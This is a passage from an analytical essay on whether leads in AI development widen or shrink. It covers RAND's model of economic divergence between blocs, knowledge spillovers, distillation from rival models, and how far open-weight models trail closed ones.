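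Finally, κ refers to research compute, and a popular model needs chips to run for its users. If a developer doubles its revenue and its total compute but uses most of the new chips to serve customers, its research compute rises much less than twofold.

### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, builds the most detailed model of resources that follow success. The two competitors are countries or blocs of countries, not companies. Sytsma examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence turns into a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

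The model tracks four gaps. X is the gap in technology, Z the gap in how widely each bloc deploys AI, H the gap in hardware for running it, and Y the gap in income per person. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold one. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps follow

growth of X = a_X · X + b · (deployment gap in use)

growth of Z = q · X + a_Z · Z − k · (excess of Z over H)

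growth of H = v · Y + a_H · H

The three coefficients a_X, a_Z and a_H describe what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that the follower catches up, and a positive one means that the gap feeds on itself. The other links connect the gaps:

- Deployment improves technology at rate b, because developers learn from how people use their systems. The gap in use is the smaller of Z and H, since AI that has no hardware to run on teaches nobody anything.
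- Better technology leads to wider deployment at rate q.
- If deployment gets ahead of hardware, the shortage holds it back at rate k.
- Higher income pays for more hardware at rate v.

When investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is X + Z, or X + H if hardware is the limit. When investment is slow, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines takes years to catch up with productivity, so only 70 percent of a new advantage shows up in income at first.

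#### When the gaps shrink

With plentiful hardware, a small lead dies out if both

a_X + a_Z < 0

a_X · a_Z > b · q

If a_X is positive and a_Z negative, the second condition fails, so self-reinforcing technology always produces divergence. The condition can also fail when both are negative. One of Sytsma's examples sets both at −0.2 and sets b and q at 0.9. At −0.2, a gap in technology or deployment would shrink by a fifth each year on its own. But a_X · a_Z is 0.04, while b · q is 0.81, so each gap widens the other faster than catching up shrinks it. In the long run, both gaps grow by 70 percent a year. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

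With scarce hardware and fast investment, the conditions are

a_Z < k

a_X + a_H + v < 0

a_X · (a_H + v) > b · v

The loop now runs from income to hardware to learning and back to income. In the flywheel example, a_H is −0.2 and v is 0.1, so the left side of the last condition is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09. The lead still grows, but at about 15 percent a year instead of 70. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it also hinders the follower, which has less income to spend on it.

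When hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the effect on income and doesn't change the conditions. When hardware is scarce, slow investment adds a gap in ordinary capital that interacts with the other three gaps, which makes the conditions more complicated.

The coefficient v has a role similar to that of κ. If income stayed constant, the hardware gap would settle at v / |a_H| times the income gap. This ratio is about 0.2 at the middle of the ranges Sytsma considers and 1 at most. The similarity is limited because this hardware runs AI throughout the economy and affects technology only through learning from use.

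#### What the simulations assume and find

Sytsma simulates 4,000 combinations of coefficients over 20 years, drawing each one uniformly from a wide range.

| Coefficient | Range |
|---|---|
| Technology gap on itself (a_X) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Deployment gap on itself (a_Z) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Hardware gap on itself (a_H) | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Learning from deployment (b) | 0 to 1 |
| Technology to deployment (q) | 0 to 1 |
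| Hardware bottleneck (k) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Income to hardware (v) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Initial advantage in X, Z and H | 0 to 1 a year |

The initial advantages last 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. Half the runs have fast investment and half slow.

The sources for these ranges vary in quality. The catch-up rates for deployment come from the spread of smartphones, and those for hardware from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The lowest value of v corresponds to present spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of world output, and the highest to a wartime effort of 10 percent. There is no precedent for b and q, so Sytsma uses the whole interval from 0 to 1.

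About 20 percent of the runs converge. In roughly half, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining runs, a little over a quarter, diverge slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

The length of the head start has almost no effect on whether a run converges, but it affects how far apart the blocs end up. With fast investment, the share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap rises from 46 percent for a 3-month head start to 62 percent for a 24-month one.

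Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) have self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive a_X. Another 80 reach it through reinvestment in hardware, and 2 through the development flywheel. A companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years for the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 for the others. It also cautions that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power.

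#### How much of the result comes from the ranges

The 96 percent depends heavily on the chosen range for a_X. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of it is positive, and every run with a positive value diverges by construction. At most three eighths of the runs could ever have converged. The expected split is:

| Technology feedback | Expected runs | Converge | Reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
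| Positive | 2,500 | none | 1,942 (78%) |
| Negative | 1,500 | about 840 (56%) | 82 (5%) |

So when technology doesn't reinforce itself, most runs converge and very few reach a hundredfold gap. If a_X had been positive in only a quarter of the runs, and the percentages within each row had stayed the same, 42 percent of all runs would have converged and about 24 percent, rather than half, would have reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma says the simulations aren't forecasts, and their percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities.

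The two-developer equations give a rough idea of plausible values for a_X. Near parity, its counterpart in those equations is the growth rate of knowledge times [p(1 − s)/(1 + s) − 1]. If knowledge triples every year and p is 1.24, this is 0.26 without leaks and −0.19 at a spillover share of 0.2. At p = 1 and the same share, it is −0.37, which is faster catch-up than any run includes. Moderate leakage can thus turn the coefficient from positive to negative. The comparison is loose, however, because Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy's methods of production, which may well spread more slowly than ways of training AI.

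The upper limit of 0.50 has a weaker basis than the lower one. Sytsma starts from Forethought's scenarios, in which automating AI research makes software progress three to six times as fast. Software now improves by about 1.4 logarithmic units a year, so quadrupling that rate would add 4.2. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the advantage remains after diffusion, which gives 0.53. But that figure is a fixed amount the leader gains each year, whereas the model multiplies a_X by the size of the lead. As a result, a leader that is 10 percent ahead gains only about 5 percent in the first year, while one that is a hundredfold ahead gains another factor of ten every year, far more than the scenarios imply.

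The ranges for b and q also make divergence more likely. Among combinations with a negative a_X, about 86 percent violate the condition b · q < a_X · a_Z, because b and q can be as high as 1 while the catch-up rates never exceed 0.36. The development flywheel would therefore be common if hardware were always plentiful. It is rare in the results because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

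An even more important assumption is that catch-up doesn't get stronger as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if it did, unlimited divergence would turn into convergence toward "a very large, but finite, gap". With additive spillovers, catch-up does get stronger as the gap grows. If there is no lag, they limit the knowledge gap to 1/s, where s is the spillover share, so a hundredfold gap would require a share below 1 percent. At a share of 0.2, the limit is fivefold, which isn't very large. The limit applies only to knowledge, so a bloc could still become far richer by building more hardware and deploying AI more widely.

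Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Measures that limit the spread of the leader's AI in other markets are much less effective. Acting earlier generally helps more than taking stronger measures.

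## What measured spillovers, lags and gaps show

Much of the RAND result depends on how strongly a follower catches up. In the two-developer equations, this depends on the spillover share and the diffusion lag. Nobody has measured either directly for AI developers. The evidence consists of case studies, a regression on released models and many estimates of how far some models trail others.

At p = 1.24, the central estimate for language models, the equations imply that a small lead shrinks if the effective spillover share is above 0.11. If discoveries take four to seven months to reach the follower and knowledge triples every year, more than 15 to 20 percent of discoveries must leak for the lead to shrink, depending on the delay. If knowledge grows tenfold a year, that threshold rises to 23 to 41 percent.

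### How discoveries reach a rival

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying existing ones or using their rivals' models. As an example of such a gap, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

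Published methods spread fastest, because anyone can read a paper on the day it appears. They also spread from followers to leaders. DeepSeek developed two well-known efficiency methods, MLA and GRPO, and the large American companies follow the research literature too. A follower that publishes its methods and releases its models may therefore leak more to a secretive leader than it absorbs in return. In the equations, this imbalance keeps the secretive developer permanently ahead.

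Researchers who change jobs carry methods with them, but no one has counted how many discoveries move this way. Some researchers move from richer developers to poorer ones, as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Others move the opposite way, especially, as Epoch AI notes, from universities to well-funded companies. The richest developers can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

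A rival can also reconstruct a method from hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Much of the help rivals get may come from knowing that something is possible. Even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

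These cases suggest a diffusion lag of roughly three to seven months for a major advance. They are much weaker evidence about the spillover share, because the leader announced every one of these advances. If a company finds a better way to filter training data and never mentions it, rivals don't know there is anything to reconstruct, and outsiders can't include it among the cases they study.

### Does copying in both directions cancel out?

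Epoch AI doubts that copying helps developers with less compute much, because those with more compute copy too. If both sides gained equally from a technique, a tenfold compute gap would remain tenfold.

When two developers leak the same share of their discoveries, the one with less compute gains proportionally more. Suppose both have the same knowledge, one has ten times the other's research compute, and λ is 0.5. The larger developer then makes 3.16 discoveries for each one the smaller developer makes. If a fifth of each developer's discoveries leak to the other, the smaller developer's progress rises by 63 percent and the larger one's by 6 percent.

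Epoch AI's conclusion still holds, for a different reason. Copying the leader's methods can at most make the follower as efficient as the leader, but the follower would need to be ten times as efficient to match the leader's models with a tenth of the training compute.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation could take a follower past that limit. The term is now commonly used in a loose sense to mean training one's own model on large numbers of answers from a rival's model. The follower then benefits from the compute that went into the rival's model, as well as from its methods.

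The compute savings from distillation vary widely by skill. With DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher, smaller Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundred times less on a mathematics test. The smallest student scored 84 percent in mathematics, compared with R1's 97, but only 34 percent in science, compared with R1's 72.

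Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the gain from distillation is several-fold across broader sets of benchmarks. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold gain.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Epoch AI is more cautious, pointing out that strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which developers have to build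 themselves.

One comparison suggests that copied methods alone do not explain how close followers are to the leader. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 of August 2025 has a capability score of 150 and an estimated training compute of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scores 148 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. If one point is worth about 15 percent more effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues found, Kimi K2.5 was about nine times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, five and a half months of progress account for a factor of 1.7, which leaves a factor of about five. Spillovers cannot explain the remaining factor, because even a spillover share of 1 only brings the follower level with the leader.

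Distillation could explain the rest, but so could tuning the model to public benchmarks. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is also speculative, and if the true figure were a fifth as high, there would be nothing left to explain.

Distillation fits the additive equation poorly because it transfers abilities only from the stronger model to the weaker one, and it transfers old abilities as well as new ones. It is closer to the equations in which a follower closes part of the gap each year. It can also improve the follower's model without the follower's researchers learning how the leader built its own. A follower that relies on distillation may therefore be further behind in research than in test scores.

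### How much progress is shared?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate progress that all developers share from advantages that belong to one. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted

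ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect represents shared progress and is the same for every developer, while the "secret sauce" is represented by a developer effect that stays the same in every period. To express an effect as a multiple of compute, we divide it by 0.79 and raise 10 to the result. The period effect was 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, so shared progress was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

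Developer effects vary more. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much.

The split between compute, shared progress and secret sauce depends on which models are compared. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. That increase alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Among small models, Mertens and colleagues compare one from Google with a later one from Nvidia that scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. In that comparison, shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally.

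In the additive model, two developers at parity have a fraction 2s/(1 + s) of their new knowledge in common, where s is the spillover share. If the split is equal, with half of that knowledge in common, s is one third, well above the 15 to 20 percent needed at today's pace.

I would not put much weight on this figure, though.

Shared progress includes developers' independent discoveries and university research, neither of which leaked from a rival, so one third may be too high. But Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of the secret sauce, so some leaks appear in their results as private advantages. The developer half of the split is the difference between Google's effect and Nvidia's, so it reflects a change of company rather than secrets that one company built up over time.

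The results are also too noisy to rank the leaders. The regression's coefficients convert to efficiency factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients. Two models from the same developer can differ 40-fold in efficiency. Oddly, the period effects put all the shared progress before mid-2024. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, the best-documented recent case of rivals copying an advance.

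### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of how far open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail closed ones range from two to ten months. Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, show that much of this spread comes from the choice of test.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on nine benchmarks chosen in advance, two of them not public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

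| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

Open models have a shorter measured lag on public benchmarks than on private ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

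Easy tests also hide differences between models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on a private programming test DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scores 78 percent. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so raising a score from 96 to 98 percent could take roughly 90 times the compute.

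The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI finds that open models lagged closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026 if an open model has caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

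The measured lag can vary by weeks depending on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it still led the open models, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on the day of a release will therefore be shorter than an average over all days.

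The measures don't agree on the trend either.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, hacking skills | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (mid-2026) |
| Raschka, on release day | 4.3 months (January 2025) | 2.1 months (November 2026) |

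Three of these lags shrink and one grows. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent figure for the lag in hacking skills, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and that figure is near the top of AISI's mid-2026 range.

Extrapolating such trends is risky. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models are now 4.4 months behind. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, but nothing in the other measures suggests that this is about to happen.

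Most leading open models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is largely a lag between China and the United States. But American open models lag too. Raschka finds that the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic, so a national chip shortage is unlikely to explain Ergo's lag.

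All these lags are probably underestimates, because they are measured from closed models' public release dates. A company may have reached the same score months earlier with an unreleased model.

### Convergence without leaks

Even a shrinking gap wouldn't prove that discoveries spread between developers. In the model in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a developer's capability depends only on its own accumulated investment, and developers invest to win head-to-head comparisons. The paper proves that all gaps shrink to zero if the returns to further investment eventually fall to zero and developers direct enough of their improvement to the areas where they trail. The second condition holds, for example, if developers that are further behind can improve more with each unit they invest.

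The first condition rules out a compounding lead. If the capability score rises with the logarithm of usable knowledge, diminishing returns put p below 1, so a lead between developers with equal compute shrinks anyway.

The data come from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and cover 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the best model and the tenth-best fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth-best fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because leading developers now release more models.

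The paper doesn't claim to have found the cause. Leaks or diminishing returns could have narrowed the gaps. Voters may also find it harder to tell good answers apart, in which case ratings would converge even if the underlying abilities didn't.

### Three followers with the same lag

Suppose a follower has been six months behind for years, while the leader's knowledge triples every year. At least three kinds of follower fit this description:

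- A pure copier does no research and adopts each of the leader's discoveries after six months.
- An independent equal has the same constant research compute as the leader, learns nothing from it and started six months later.
- A smaller independent developer always has 58 percent of the leader's research compute. If both triple their compute every year, it has the compute that the leader had six months ago. With p below 1, it ends up with the knowledge the leader had six months ago too.

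In all three cases, K₂(t) = K₁(t − ½), with time in years. The follower's curve is the leader's curve delayed by six months, so we cannot tell which kind of follower it is from any amount of data on the two curves.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily reveal the answer. If each developer speeds up when it reaches a certain level of knowledge, because its AI can then do more of the research, all three followers speed up six months after the leader. Once the leader's knowledge is growing 100-fold a year, it has ten times as much knowledge as any of them.

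The three differ if the speed-up reaches both developers on the same day. Suppose another company starts selling an AI researcher that makes everyone's research 4.2 times as productive, enough to raise yearly growth from 3-fold to 100-fold at p = 1. The table shows the situation a year later, with p and λ both 0.5 for the smaller developer and its rival.

| Follower | Lag before | Lag a year later | Ratio gap before | Ratio gap a year later |
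|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure copier | 6 months | 6 months | 1.7 | 10 |
| Independent equal | 6 months | 1.4 months | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Smaller independent developer | 6 months | 3.2 months | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The copier still takes six months to adopt a discovery, and the leader now makes far more progress in that time. The independent developers can use the new tool in their own research, so they keep pace. For the smaller one, the boost fades because p is below 1, and its lag gradually returns to six months.

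If the leader stops, all three followers catch up after six months. The copier then has nothing left to copy, but the other two overtake the leader.

Real followers don't fit any of the three exactly. A pure copier wouldn't have invented MLA or GRPO. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, although some of those experiments may be meant to work out rivals' methods. These companies aren't independent equals either, because their compute budgets are much smaller than the leaders'.

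Epoch AI tentatively favours an explanation like the third. It guesses that the capability gap has stayed similar because the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much. This could explain why the lag is steady, but not why it is so short. If compute triples every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 25 months behind in compute, and without leaks it would end up 25 months behind in knowledge too. The measured lags are ten months or less. Leaks, distillation and tuning to benchmarks must account for the difference, unless the compute gap is much smaller than tenfold for the developers of the best open models.

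### What would tell them apart

The most informative event would be for a leader to keep its new models and methods private while continuing its research. A follower that relied on copying would stall once it had used what had already leaked, whereas one that developed independently would progress as before.

The usual measures of lag would be misleading in that situation, because followers appear to catch up when the best public model stops improving, even if the hidden gap is growing. The follower's own pace is a better guide. In Epoch AI's data, the best open model's score rose by about five points between December 2025 and April 2026, or roughly one point a month. An independent developer would continue at that pace, while a follower like Gan's, which gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, would slow to about 0.2 points a month.

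Restrictions on distillation provide a partial test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as developers face both a crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips. A longer lag alone wouldn't show which restriction caused it. But losing access to a rival's outputs should slow progress within a few months, mainly in skills that distillation transfers well, such as mathematics. A chip shortage should also slow developers that never distilled and limit the size of their next training runs.

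A change in the compute ratio would also help explain the follower's lag. If the follower's share of compute doubled and its lag barely changed, the lag would probably come from the time it takes to copy. If the lag shortened over the following year or two, the follower's own research would be the more likely explanation.

Researchers could also record which developer uses each new method first, because a developer working independently should sometimes use a method before the leader reveals it, and one that only copies never would. Companies hold much of this evidence, but it would still be useful if published a year or two later. Dated records of when each developer first tried a method would give the spillover share and the diffusion lag more directly than any benchmark can.
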